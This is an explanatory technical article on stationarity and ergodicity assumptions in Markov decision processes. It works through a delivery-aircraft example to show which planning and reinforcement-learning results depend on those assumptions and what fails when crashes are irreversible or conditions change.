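# Stationarity and ergodicity assumptions in decision-making under uncertainty, and what their failure means for autonomous aircraft

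## What do stationarity and ergodicity mean in a decision problem?

Decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how to choose actions, often in sequence, when their outcomes depend partly on chance. Examples include routing a delivery aircraft, ordering stock for a shop and steering a robot across a crowded room. The standard mathematical description is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of repeated choice in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) find essentially the same formulation, in different notations, in optimal control, operations research, robotics, economics and machine learning (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

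Methods that plan or learn with MDPs usually assume stationarity and ergodicity. Stationarity means that the rules of the environment stay the same over time. Ergodicity, in the sense that matters most for learning, means that every situation can be reached from every other, so no mistake is permanent. An autonomous aircraft satisfies neither assumption, because wind, traffic and the airframe change, and a crash ends the sequence of decisions.

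Both words have other technical meanings, and papers do not always specify which one applies. The differences are easiest to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand.

### The model and a delivery problem

Blackwell's *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962) describes the model much as it is described today. A system has a finite number of states. Periodically, "say once a day", someone observes the state and picks an action. The system then yields an immediate income and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. A discount factor, now usually written γ, makes a unit of income n steps in the future worth γⁿ today.

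Current textbooks list the same ingredients: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward R(s, a) and the discount factor. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Markov property requires that the past matter only through the present state, so the state must include everything about the past that is still relevant to the future.

Suppose a delivery aircraft makes one trip per time step and is either in service or crashed. On each trip it can fly over a ridge or through a valley. The ridge earns a reward of 10, but with probability p = 0.001 the aircraft crashes on the way, earns nothing and never flies again. The valley earns 8 and carries no risk. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The example and its numbers are invented, but *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar choice, in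 which a delivery robot can take a short route with a 1% chance of destruction on each trip or a safe route that takes twice as long.

The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

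In words, the value of a state is the expected reward of the best action now plus the discounted average value of the states that action could lead to. The equation reduces an endless sequence of choices to a single choice, provided the values on the right-hand side are correct.

A crashed aircraft earns nothing, so its value is 0. Write V for the value of an aircraft in service that always takes the ridge. With probability 1−p it collects 10 and faces the same situation again, so V = (1−p)(10 + γV), which gives

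V = 10(1−p) / (1−γ(1−p)) ≈ 909.

Always taking the valley is worth 8/(1−0.99) = 800, less than always taking the ridge. The Bellman equation confirms that mixing the two would not help, since taking the valley once and the ridge ever after is worth 907.9, or 1.1 less than always taking the ridge. That difference is the extra 1.99 the ridge earns on average on the present trip, minus an expected loss of 0.90 from the 0.001 chance of forfeiting a future worth about 900.

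By the same calculation, the two routes are equally good when the gain on the present trip, 2−10p, equals the expected loss of future reward, 792p. This happens at a risk of p = 2/802, or about 0.0025. The valley is better at any higher risk.

Much of this depends on the discount factor γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) describes two interpretations of a discount factor that is part of the problem itself. The first is a preference for earlier rewards, as with interest on money. The second is a 1−γ chance at every step that the whole process stops for reasons outside the decision-maker's control. Under the second interpretation, the delivery operation has a 1% chance of closing down after each trip and is expected to last about 100 trips. The term γ(1−p) in the denominator is then the probability that the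 operation continues and the aircraft survives.

Dewanto and Gallagher warn that a constant γ may describe endings badly when they depend on the state or the action. A crash on the ridge is such an ending, which is why p has to sit in the transition probabilities. And if γ rises to 0.999, so that the operation can expect about 1,000 trips, the routes tie at a risk of only 0.00025. The ridge at p = 0.001 is then a bad choice, although nothing about the ridge has changed. (Whether an expected sum is the right thing to maximise for a single aircraft at all is a separate dispute.)

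### What the state leaves out

Using a single loss probability for the ridge is already a modelling decision, because it leaves the wind out of the state. Suppose the wind over the ridge is strong on one trip in five, independently from trip to trip, and that the loss probability is 0.003 in strong wind and 0.0005 otherwise. The average is still 0.001. A planner that includes the wind in its state can send the aircraft over the ridge in light wind and through the valley in strong wind. This raises the value of the operation, calculated before each day's wind reading, by about 14, from 909 to about 923.

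Aircraft seldom have such exact knowledge. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a satellite-navigation receiver may measure a robot's position directly but not its heading. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) handles this by adding a set of possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. The decision-maker can't see the state itself, so it plans with a probability distribution over states, called the belief, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every observation. Suppose the wind sensor is right 90% of the time. A reading of "strong" then raises the probability of strong wind from 0.2 to about 0.69 and the risk on the ridge to about 0.0022, which is only just enough to favour the valley. Because the two routes are then almost equally good, acting on the warning gains very little. The operation is worth about 910 in all, and the sensor adds less than 1 of the 14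 points that a perfect one would add. The Bellman equation still applies, with beliefs in place of states, but a belief can take infinitely many values even when there are only two kinds of wind, so solving the equation takes more computation.

### From gases to dynamic programming

According to *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics*, Ludwig Boltzmann coined the word "ergodic" while trying to connect the mechanics of individual particles with the large-scale behaviour of a gas. Under his ergodic hypothesis, the average of a physical quantity over a statistical distribution of states equals its average over time as one system evolves. Physicists relied on this hypothesis for decades without a proof. Moore (2015), in *Ergodic theorem, ergodic theory, and statistical mechanics*, credits the breakthrough on this 60-year-old problem to John von Neumann and George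 Birkhoff, who published the first ergodic theorems almost simultaneously in 1931 and 1932.

In physics, ergodicity in Boltzmann's sense presupposes a kind of stationarity. If the distribution drifts, an average over infinite time seems pointless, as *Revisions of the Phenomenological and Statistical Statements of the Second Law* observes, because there is no single distribution for it to match.

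Dynamic programming is Bellman's method of solving a long problem backwards from its end or by repeatedly applying his equation. Stationarity and ergodicity entered it through Markov chains, the random sequences of states that arise once a policy is fixed. Howard (1960) combined dynamic programming and Markov chains in a book and, as Dewanto and Gallagher recount, studied the average reward per step, which stays finite where an undiscounted total may not. Averaging over an endless run raises the old question of whether the run always settles into the same pattern or into one of several, depending on chance and on where it began. By 1973, the word "ergodic" could appear in a title without further comment, as in *Average Reward Markovian Decision Processes in the Completely Ergodic Case* (Iwamoto, 1973). Machine learning researchers later applied the word to the decision problem as a whole,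 before any policy is chosen, which changed its meaning again.

### Three uses of "stationary"

In a stationary model, the transition probabilities and rewards do not depend on the date or time step. Dewanto and Gallagher call this "time-homogeneous". The delivery problem is stationary because p is 0.001 on every trip. If winter ice raises the risk and the state does not include the season, the model is no longer stationary.

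Change that follows a known timetable does fairly little harm. Gammelli and colleagues state the finite version of the problem with a separate transition rule and cost for every time step, and dynamic programming solves it by working backwards from the last step, provided each rule is known in advance. If the air force closes the ridge every Friday, a planner can add the day of the week to the state, and the enlarged model is stationary again. Changes that nobody foresaw or measured are harder to handle because nobody can write them into the state. Baumann and colleagues note that even a stationary environment can look non-stationary to a learner, either because it is too complex for the learner to model or because other learners share it and keep revising their behaviour. The second cause applies to an aircraft flying among other companies' adaptive aircraft.

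A policy can also be stationary, meaning that it uses the same rule at every time. "Always take the ridge" is stationary, and so is "take the valley whenever the wind is strong", because the rule stays the same even though the wind varies. An exercise in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* shows how a stationary model can require a non-stationary policy. A drone has to cross a 20-by-20 grid with a storm at a fixed point. The storm is more likely to push the drone in a random direction when the drone is nearer the storm's centre. With the exercise's numbers, the probability is about 0.30 where the drone starts and about 0.77 at its destination. Every step short of the destination adds a penalty of 1, and a drone that has not arrived after 100 steps runs out of fuel and crashes, which adds a penalty of 100. Although the storm never changes, the best move from a given cell can depend on how many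 steps the drone has taken. The drone should minimise its expected travel time while it has plenty of fuel, but once fuel is low its priority should be to maximise its chance of arriving. If the state included the remaining fuel, the policy would be stationary.

In probability theory, a distribution of states is stationary when one more step leaves it unchanged. After a while, an aircraft holding its altitude in gusty air is as likely to be within ten metres of its target height at minute 40 as at minute 20. The distribution of the distance it has flown never settles in this way. Baumann and colleagues draw the same contrast between a controller that regulates the water level in a tank and a robot that must cover as much ground as possible.

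In the delivery aircraft example, the model and the policy "always take the ridge" are both stationary, but the distribution of states changes with every trip. The probability that the aircraft is still in service is about 0.90 after 100 trips and 0.37 after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards 0. The only stationary distribution under this policy is the one in which the aircraft has crashed with probability 1.

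### Three uses of "ergodic"

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an MDP ergodic if any state is reachable from any other under some suitable policy, or informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Such an MDP is more precisely called communicating. For example, an aircraft that lands at the wrong airfield can refuel and fly on to the right one. Moldovan and Abbeel's counterexample is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover by itself after a crash. The crashed state is a trap, meaning a low-reward state that no action leads out of. They criticize researchers for presenting the absence of traps as a harmless technical assumption of their learning guarantees, although it rarely holds in practical problems.

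An MDP's diameter measures how close it is to having a trap. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) defines the diameter as the largest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each journey. It is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating, and in the delivery problem it is infinite. If the operator can replace a crashed aircraft after an average wait of 30 trips, the diameter falls to 1,000, which is the average number of steps an aircraft takes to crash even if it takes the ridge every time. The diameter therefore depends on how hard bad states are to reach as well as how hard they are to leave. Whether replacement removes the trap also depends on what the modeller includes in the state, since a new aircraft does not undo a bystander's injury from the crash.

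An ergodic chain is a narrower notion, because it concerns the sequence of states under one fixed policy. Every state must be reachable from every other under that policy, and the sequence must not be locked in a cycle. A patrol aircraft that visits four waypoints in a fixed order can reach each waypoint from any other, but it is locked in a cycle, so its starting point determines exactly where it is after any number of steps. If the aircraft sometimes circles a waypoint for one extra step, that breaks the cycle and the chain is ergodic. Dewanto and Gallagher note that the definition used in ergodic theory proper does not involve cycles, so the extra step would not be needed there. Even without it, the aircraft spends a quarter of its time at each waypoint in the long run.

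Some authors extend this notion to the whole MDP, but their definitions differ. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) calls an MDP ergodic if every stationary policy produces an ergodic chain. Baumann and colleagues, following a standard textbook, require every deterministic stationary policy to lead to a single set of states that the process keeps revisiting. Moldovan and Abbeel require only that some policy connect each pair of states, which is a much weaker condition. For example, an aircraft that can wait at either of two airfields or fly between them can always get from one to the other, so the MDP is communicating. But the policy "wait wherever you are" splits the states into two sets with no movement between them, so the MDP is not ergodic under the stricter definitions.

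Reward ergodicity is closest to what Boltzmann had in mind. It holds when the average reward over one endless run equals the average over many parallel runs. Baumann and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which the average over parallel runs must match at every time step, from an asymptotic one, in which it must match only in the long run. Both can fail even if no aircraft crashes. Suppose an operator permanently assigns each new aircraft by coin toss to a coastal base, where trips earn 8, or a mountain base, where they earn 6. The fleet averages 7 per trip, but each aircraft averages either 8 or 6, however long it flies.

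In the delivery problem, the strong version fails for aircraft that always take the ridge, but the asymptotic version holds. A thousand such aircraft earn an average of 9.99 each on their first trip, while any one of them, followed forever, eventually crashes and has a long-run average of 0. The fleet's average falls to 3.7 by the thousandth trip and 0.07 by the five-thousandth, and eventually reaches 0 too. The two averages then agree because every aircraft has crashed, so agreement between them is not a sign of safety. Always taking the valley earns 8 per trip and satisfies even the strong version, although the MDP still contains the trap.

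The delivery problem has a stationary model and a mistake that nobody can undo, but a model can also be nonstationary when every mistake can be undone. Suppose the ridge policy and the 30-trip replacement stay the same, but the risk on the ridge alternates between 0.001 in a long summer and 0.004 in an equally long winter, and the state doesn't include the season. Every state is then reachable from every other at all times of year, so there is no trap, but the model is not stationary. Reward ergodicity also fails, because the fleet averages about 9.7 per trip in late summer and 8.9 in late winter, while a single aircraft slot averages about 9.3 over many years and replacements.

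## Which results of dynamic programming and learning need these assumptions?

Dynamic programming itself needs neither stationarity nor ergodicity, but some results built on it assume one or both. Stationarity lets a planner use the same table of values and the same decision rule at every date. Ergodicity, in its several forms, matters when the planner does not discount the future or has to learn the model by acting.

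### Planning over a fixed number of trips

Backward induction is dynamic programming over a fixed number of steps. The planner gives every state a value of 0 after the last step and then works towards the present with

Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ Rₜ(s, a) + Σ Pₜ(s′ | s, a) Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

Each calculation uses only the rules for step t and the values for step t + 1, so the rules may differ from step to step.

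Suppose the delivery operation will close after exactly 300 trips and doesn't discount. The risk on the ridge is 0.001 for the first 200 trips, in summer, and 0.01 for the last 100, in winter. If an aircraft can expect to earn W after the present trip, taking the ridge instead of the valley raises its expected reward now by 2−10p and lowers its expected future reward by pW. The ridge is the better route only while W is below 190 in winter or 1,990 in summer. Calculated backward from the last trip, W is below 190 only for the last 22 trips and below 1,990 only for the last 237. The best plan is to take the valley for 63 trips, the ridge for 137, the valley for 78 and the ridge for the last 22. This plan is worth about 2,499, compared with 2,400 for the valley throughout and about 2,326 for the ridge throughout.

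The trap causes no difficulty here, because a crashed aircraft has a value of 0 at every step and the calculation doesn't depend on whether it can return to service.

The planner does need the right timetable. A planner that expected the risk to stay at 0.001 all year would choose the valley for 77 trips and the ridge for the remaining 223, including the whole winter. It would expect to earn about 2,614 but would earn about 2,328 on average, less than it would earn by always choosing the valley.

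### Why discounting gives a single answer

When an operation has no end date, there is no last trip to work back from, so discounted dynamic programming solves for a fixed point instead. The right-hand side of the Bellman equation defines a function B that turns one table of guessed values into another. Value iteration applies B repeatedly. The fixed point is the table of true values, which B leaves unchanged.

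To see why there is only one such table, take any two tables V and W, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. Now apply B to both. For a given state and action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations and cancels. What remains is γ times a weighted average of the gaps, which can't exceed γd. The best action under V is therefore worth at most γd less under W, and the same holds the other way round, so the two maxima also differ by at most γd:

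max over s of |BV(s) − BW(s)| ≤ γ × max over s of |V(s) − W(s)|

Mathematicians call such an operation a contraction. With γ = 0.99, every round removes at least 1% of the gap. Two different fixed points can't exist, because the gap between them would have to be at most 0.99 times itself. In the delivery problem, this bound guarantees that value iteration starting from a guess of 0 comes within 1 of the true value, 909, after 678 rounds. It takes only 617, because each round also multiplies the error by the aircraft's chance of surviving a trip.

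The proof requires stationarity because it uses the same B in every round. Since the values are the same on every date, the best action in each state is too, so a stationary policy is optimal. The proof does not require that one state be reachable from another, so the discounted theory needs no form of ergodicity.

If the rules change on a known timetable, each date has its own operation Bₜ, which is still a contraction, and the solution is a sequence of value tables, one for each date. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an optimal policy still exists in this setting and consists of a separate decision rule for each time step. They trace dynamic programming under non-stationary conditions to work by Hinderer in the 1970s. Discounting limits how much of the timetable the planner has to know. In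 the delivery problem, everything after the next 688 trips is worth less than 1 today, so a correct forecast for those 688 trips gives the present value to within 1.

At γ = 1, B may not be a contraction. In the delivery problem, it then turns a guess V for an aircraft in service into the larger of 0.999(10 + V) and 8 + V. When V is above 1,990, the valley is the better choice and gives 8 + V, so guesses of 2,000 and 3,000 both rise by 8 in every round and stay 1,000 apart.

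*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) recovers a contraction for one undiscounted problem, maximising the probability of ever reaching a target. The result requires that the process is certain to end whatever the decision-maker does, and it weights the error in each state by the expected time until the end. The delivery problem would meet this condition if the valley were closed. Every aircraft would then eventually crash, after 1,000 trips on average, and the 0.001 chance of a crash per trip would have the same effect as a discount factor of 0.999. With the valley open, the condition fails because an aircraft can stay in service forever.

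### Average reward and the starting state

A planner who does not discount future rewards in an endless operation can maximise the average reward per step, but this average may depend on the starting state.

For a single policy, the usual remedy is to assume that its chain is unichain. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (Mustafin, Sheng and Baumann, 2025) defines this as having a single recurrent class, which is a set of states that the process keeps revisiting. The chain may also have states that the process eventually leaves for good. Under this assumption, the long-run average is the same from every starting state.

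"Always take the valley" is not unichain, because an aircraft stays in whichever state it starts in. Its average is 8 if the aircraft starts in service and 0 if it starts crashed. "Always take the ridge" is unichain, because every aircraft ends up crashed, and its average is 0 from either start. The unichain condition makes a policy's average the same from every starting state, but a policy that always leads to a crash can still satisfy it.

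The best achievable average doesn't depend on the starting state if the MDP as a whole is communicating. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) uses a slightly weaker condition, weakly communicating, which also allows some states that the process leaves for good under every policy. If an MDP has several separate communicating sets, the best average can differ between them.

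The replacement version of the delivery problem, with its average wait of 30 trips, shows what the condition provides. The ridge earns 9,990 per cycle of 1,030 steps, or about 9.70 per step. An operator who starts with a crashed aircraft loses about 30 × 9.70 = 291 while waiting for the replacement, and an endless average spreads that loss over so many steps that it vanishes. The average-reward version of the Bellman equation keeps the two quantities apart:

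g + h(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′) ]

Here g is the average reward, or gain, and h(s) is the bias, the one-off advantage of starting in state s. The equation has a single g for all states, so an early mistake can change only the bias. If a crash is permanent, an aircraft that could have flown the valley loses 8 on every later trip, so the planner needs a separate g for each state.

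The unichain condition also affects how quickly value iteration finds a good policy. In discounted problems, worst-case theory guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor of γ, the discount factor, per iteration, which becomes useless as γ approaches 1. Mustafin and colleagues ran value iteration on a nine-state example and a random ten-state MDP, with discount factors up to 0.999. They measured the difference between the largest and smallest errors, because adding the same amount to every value does not change which action is best. This difference shrank by a roughly constant factor well below 1 per iteration. They then proved convergence at such a geometric rate for both discounted and average reward, provided that the optimal policy is unique and unichain.

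### Learning without a model

All of this assumes that the planner knows the probabilities. Q-learning estimates the values from experience, without ever estimating the probabilities themselves. It keeps a number Q(s, a) for every state and action, and after each step it moves the relevant number part of the way towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1−α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

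The step size α controls how far the number moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard theorem. In a finite discounted MDP with bounded rewards, the numbers converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and, for each state-action pair, the step sizes add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Using α = 1/n at the nth visit to a pair satisfies both step-size conditions. The infinite sum lets the learner recover from any bad initial guess, and the finite sum of squares makes the effect of random noise shrink to zero.

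The theorem assumes stationarity because it keeps the MDP fixed while the learner collects samples. The shrinking step sizes that remove noise also make the learner respond more and more slowly to any later change in the MDP. A constant step size would keep it responsive, but its estimates would keep fluctuating.

The requirement of infinitely many visits is a form of recoverability. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) notes that the step-size condition already implies it, since steps no larger than 1 can only sum to infinity over infinitely many visits. A single real aircraft can't meet this requirement, because if it keeps trying the ridge, it will crash after 1,000 ridge flights on average and never fly again. Every ridge flight before the crash earns 10, so the aircraft's table doesn't reflect the risk until the crash lowers the entry for the ridge, when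 the aircraft has no decisions left to make.

Chen and Allen's experiments show that learning separate values for each time step can replace the assumption of stationarity. In a grid world whose rules change over time, versions of Q-learning that did this found the best routes, while ordinary Q-learning failed. These versions don't need the schedule of changes in advance, but they must be trained on the same schedule many times, because the visiting condition now applies to every combination of time step, state and action. They therefore can't average over a change in the wind that happens only once.

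### Regret and the diameter

A guarantee of convergence in the limit does not bound how much reward a learner loses while learning. A stricter standard is regret, the total reward a learner loses over time compared with a reference policy. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) bounds the regret of an algorithm called UCRL2, which applies the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty. UCRL2 counts what has happened after each action and forms the set of all MDPs that are statistically compatible with the counts. It then picks the MDP with the highest achievable average reward and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It recomputes the set and the policy when it has used some action in some state as often during the current period as in all earlier periods together.

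With S states, A actions per state, rewards between 0 and 1, and diameter D, the regret after T steps is, with probability at least 1−δ, no more than

34 · D · S · √( A · T · log(T/δ) )

The square root of T means that the average loss per step tends to zero. The diameter appears because a poor action may lead the learner into a bad part of the MDP, and returning can take up to D steps. Jaksch and colleagues also show that some dependence on D is unavoidable. For any algorithm, there are MDPs on which the expected regret is at least 0.015 · √(DSAT), provided S, A and T are large enough. Earlier regret bounds of this kind assumed that every policy eventually reaches every state, a much stronger assumption than a finite diameter.

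A finite regret bound can still be too large to be useful. The delivery operation with replacement has two states, two actions and a diameter of 1,000. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, the bound stays above the largest possible loss, 1 per trip, for about the first 270 billion trips. The actual regret could be far smaller, because the bound must hold for every MDP with the same number of states and actions and the same diameter. Halving the risk on the ridge would make the operation safer but double the diameter, and therefore the bound.

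The span of the bias, the advantage of starting in the best state over starting in the worst, is a better measure for this case. It is only about 29 here on the scaled rewards, since the worst start means a wait of 30 trips. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) tests SCAL, an algorithm that exploits a small span. The experimenters increased the diameter of a small MDP while its span stayed near 1. The regret of UCRL, the family that includes UCRL2, grew in proportion to the diameter, but SCAL's didn't. However, SCAL needs an upper bound on the span in advance. Jaksch and colleagues mention a method from other researchers that avoids this requirement, but Fruit and colleagues later reported a major flaw in that method's proof.

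An infinite diameter removes the UCRL2 guarantee. One cause, harmless in itself, is that the model contains states the learner can never reach. Fruit and colleagues give the example of Mountain Car, a standard test problem, where a grid of positions and speeds includes physically impossible combinations. UCRL assigns the highest possible reward to any state it has never seen, so it keeps searching for these states and its regret grows in proportion to time. Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops searching for an unseen state once it has tried an action often enough without reaching that state.

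The other way is a trap, and TUCRL does not protect against it. The abstract claims efficient learning "in any finite Markov Decision Process", but the analysis assumes that the starting state can be reached from every state the learner can reach. A crash violates this assumption. TUCRL's rule for unseen states would also be dangerous in an aircraft. In the delivery problem, after 10,000 trips, about 50 ridge flights without a crash would be enough for the algorithm to treat a crash there as impossible. At the true risk of 0.001, an aircraft completes 50 flights without a crash 95% of the time. UCRL's optimism would be no safer, because it would treat the never-visited crashed state as highly rewarding unless a designer had specified otherwise.

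Some learning guarantees don't depend on the diameter because they define regret differently. Jaksch and colleagues describe a discounted version, due to Strehl and Littman, that compares the learner with the best policy from whatever state the learner has reached. A crashed aircraft adds no further regret under this definition, because the best policy can't earn anything from the wreck either. The guarantee still holds after a crash only because this regret excludes the reward the aircraft would have earned had it not crashed.

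### Resets as a hidden assumption

Most learning experiments avoid traps by ending the episode when the simulated vehicle crashes and returning it to the start. Fruit and colleagues note that tasks with such resets satisfy their assumption about the starting state, and their examples include Mountain Car, Atari games and balancing a pole on a cart. Chang and Bansal likewise let their learner return to the initial state at any step. Because the learner can continue after every crash, it can repeat the fatal choice as often as the visiting condition requires.

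When a reset is used only to collect data, the program still gives the crashed state a value of 0, as Chang and Bansal do for every ending that misses the target. Discounted Q-learning on the delivery problem would then converge to 909 for the ridge. This is the correct value for an aircraft that cannot fly again after a crash, even though the learner crashed many times in the simulator.

If the program instead treats the restart as an ordinary transition, it computes values for a different problem, in which a crash loses only the reward for one trip. The ridge is then worth 9.99/0.01 = 999 and is the better route at any crash risk below 0.2. The limit was about 0.0025 when crashes were permanent, so this small change in how the program handles the end of an episode raises the acceptable risk eightyfold.

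Outside the simulator, resetting after a crash means buying a new aircraft. If each ridge flight has a 0.001 risk of a crash, a learner needs 10,000 flights to see ten crashes on average. Simulating that many flights takes little compute, but an operator flying them would lose ten aircraft on average. Resets also don't make the environment stationary, because replacing an aircraft doesn't restore earlier weather conditions.

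### From ergodic chains to ergodic rewards

Reward ergodicity means that one long run and many parallel runs agree. It is a property of the rewards, whereas the conditions above concern states. Baumann and colleagues connect it to those conditions in two theorems, both for a stationary model with finitely many states and actions, whose rewards depend only on the current step.

The stronger theorem assumes that the chain is ergodic and that its initial state is drawn at random from its stationary distribution. The rewards are then ergodic at every time step, because the expected reward is the same at every step and, by the law of large numbers, equals the average reward over one infinitely long run.

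Whether the strong version holds depends on the starting condition. In the replacement version of the delivery problem, an operator who always takes the ridge has an aircraft in service about 97% of the time in the long run. If the whole fleet starts with new aircraft, they earn an average of 9.99 each on the first trip, above the long-run average of 9.70, so the strong version fails. It would hold if about 3% of the places in the fleet were waiting for a replacement on the first day.

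The weaker theorem drops the condition on how the chain starts. If the chain is unichain and doesn't get locked in a cycle, the two averages agree in the long run. This covers the ridge policy with permanent crashes, where both averages are eventually 0. The conditions in both theorems are sufficient but not necessary. As Baumann and colleagues point out, constant rewards are ergodic however the chain moves between states, which is why the valley passes the strong test.

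Requiring every policy to be unichain would exclude many harmless problems, such as the earlier one with two airfields. Baumann and colleagues therefore propose requiring only that every state be escapable, meaning that the decision-maker can get from it to the set of states that the optimal policy keeps revisiting. They state this condition in prose, without a separate proof. The two airfields meet it and a permanent crash doesn't, so it separates harmless problems from harmful ones more sensibly than the unichain condition does. However, it doesn't limit how long the escape may take or require a learner to know the way out.

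The table sets out what each result requires.

| Result | Assumption needed | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction over a fixed number of steps | The planner knows the rules for every step; no stationarity or ergodicity | The plan is optimal for the wrong model |
| One table of discounted values and an optimal stationary policy | Stationary model, bounded rewards, γ below 1; no ergodicity | With known changes, the planner needs a table and a rule for each date; at γ = 1 the contraction can fail |
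| Average reward of a policy that doesn't depend on the start | Stationary model and a unichain policy | Different starting states can have different averages |
| Best average reward that doesn't depend on the start | Stationary model that is communicating or weakly communicating | An early mistake can lower the average permanently |
| Convergence of Q-learning | Stationary model, bounded rewards, γ below 1, endless visits to every state and action, suitably shrinking steps | The estimates may never reach the correct values |
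| UCRL2 regret bound | Stationary model with a finite diameter | The bound becomes infinite, and regret can grow in proportion to time |
| TUCRL regret bound | Stationary model in which the start is reachable from every state the learner can get to | The guarantee doesn't cover traps |
| Reward ergodicity at every step | Ergodic chain that starts in its stationary distribution (sufficient) | The fleet's average on a given trip can differ from one aircraft's long-run average |
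| Reward ergodicity in the long run | Unichain policy without a fixed cycle (sufficient) | The two averages can differ permanently |

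## What goes wrong when the environment changes?

A planner that assumes a stationary model makes bad decisions when it keeps using probabilities that no longer hold. The damage depends on how large the change is and on what the planner knows about it. In *NS-Gym*, a simulation toolkit for MDPs that change over time, Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask four questions about any change: what changes, how it changes, whether the decision-maker can detect it, and whether the decision-maker can know the new values. A change can be detected without the new values being known. For example, a monitor may detect that a motor is drawing too much current, but the planner still lacks transition probabilities for an aircraft with a failing motor.

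### Six kinds of change

Scheduled change is the easiest to handle. If a military range next to the valley closes its airspace at published hours, the planner can work backwards through the timetable, as it did with the 300-trip season.

Wind doesn't change on a fixed schedule, but a weather mast on the ridge can measure it before each trip. The planner then has the current conditions, but only probabilities for future ones.

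Without a mast, the change may be hidden. The air over the ridge might switch between smooth and turbulent regimes, and the aircraft has to infer the current regime from how rough the flight is. Keplinger and colleagues let the time between switches follow any distribution, so the chance of a switch can depend on how long the current regime has lasted.

Slow drift, such as batteries losing capacity or propeller blades eroding, is hard to see in any single flight. Suppose wear raises the crash risk on the ridge by 0.00001 per trip, starting from 0.001. The valley becomes the better route after about 150 trips, when the ridge risk reaches 0.0025. By then an aircraft that has always taken the ridge has had only a 23% chance of crashing, so most aircraft pass the switching point without crashing.

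A fault in the aircraft can change what every command does. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026), a survey of pretrained models that adapt only through the record of experience in their input, distinguishes this from a change in the surroundings. If an aileron jams, "bank left" produces a different motion everywhere, so records from every route become misleading at once, whereas stronger wind over the ridge affects only the records from the ridge.

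Finally, other agents may adapt. A rival company's route planner may avoid the valley when it is crowded and return when it is empty. Zhu and Han (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria* that many networked environments evolve in response to the agents' own actions. An operator that has always flown the ridge may have years of data on an uncrowded valley, but those data don't predict how the rival will react when the operator moves there.

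These categories depend on the planner's information as well as on the physics. Ice on the wings is an observed change for an aircraft with an ice detector and a hidden one for an aircraft without one.

### A model that is out of date

In the delivery problem, the ridge is worth 909 at a crash risk of 0.001 and the valley is worth 800. Suppose the wind rises for good, the risk on the ridge becomes 0.01, and the planner doesn't know. It keeps choosing the ridge, which is now worth only

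V = 10 × 0.99 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 497.

The valley is still worth 800, so a planner that keeps using the outdated model loses about 303. Switching to the valley early would avoid most of this loss. The planner loses only 6 if it switches after one trip in the new wind, 55 if it switches after ten, and about 153, half of the total, if it switches after 35.

The rewards give little warning during those 35 trips. An aircraft has a 70% chance of completing all of them without a crash, and it receives a reward of 10 each time, more than it would have received in the valley. Run and Ding list delayed feedback as a separate difficulty because evidence of a change may arrive only after an irreversible choice.

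### One average for two kinds of weather

A planner can also go wrong with an accurate long-run estimate. Suppose one trip in ten is windy, independently of the others, and the risk of crashing on the ridge is 0.01 in wind and 0.001 otherwise. A planner that ignores the wind and pools all its records will find an average risk of 0.0019. More data will only confirm this figure, because it is the true average.

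At a crash risk of 0.0019, the ridge route has a value of about 840, so the planner takes it on every trip, including the windy ones. On a windy trip, the ridge yields 1.9 more reward than the valley on average, but the extra crash risk lowers expected future reward by about 8.3. The planner therefore loses about 6.4 in expected reward each time it flies the ridge in wind.

As in the earlier wind example, a planner that sees the wind before each trip can choose its route accordingly. The value before the day's wind reading then satisfies

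V = 0.9 × 0.999 × (10 + γV) + 0.1 × (8 + γV),

which gives about 899. Pooling thus costs 59.

Pooling calm and windy trips can also make the planner too cautious. If one trip in five is windy, the average risk is 0.0028 and the ridge appears to be worth 781, so the planner always takes the valley and earns 800. A planner that could detect the wind would earn about 889 by using the ridge on calm days. The pooled estimate is again correct, but relying on it reduces earnings by about 89.

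### Putting the missing variable into the state

Adding the wind to the state, which engineers call state augmentation, restores stationarity because the probabilities for a given wind no longer depend on the date. A windy trip over the ridge carries a risk of 0.01 whether it is in March or October. The wind can vary, as long as the rule by which it varies stays the same. If windy days tend to follow windy days, the transition probabilities can include that too.

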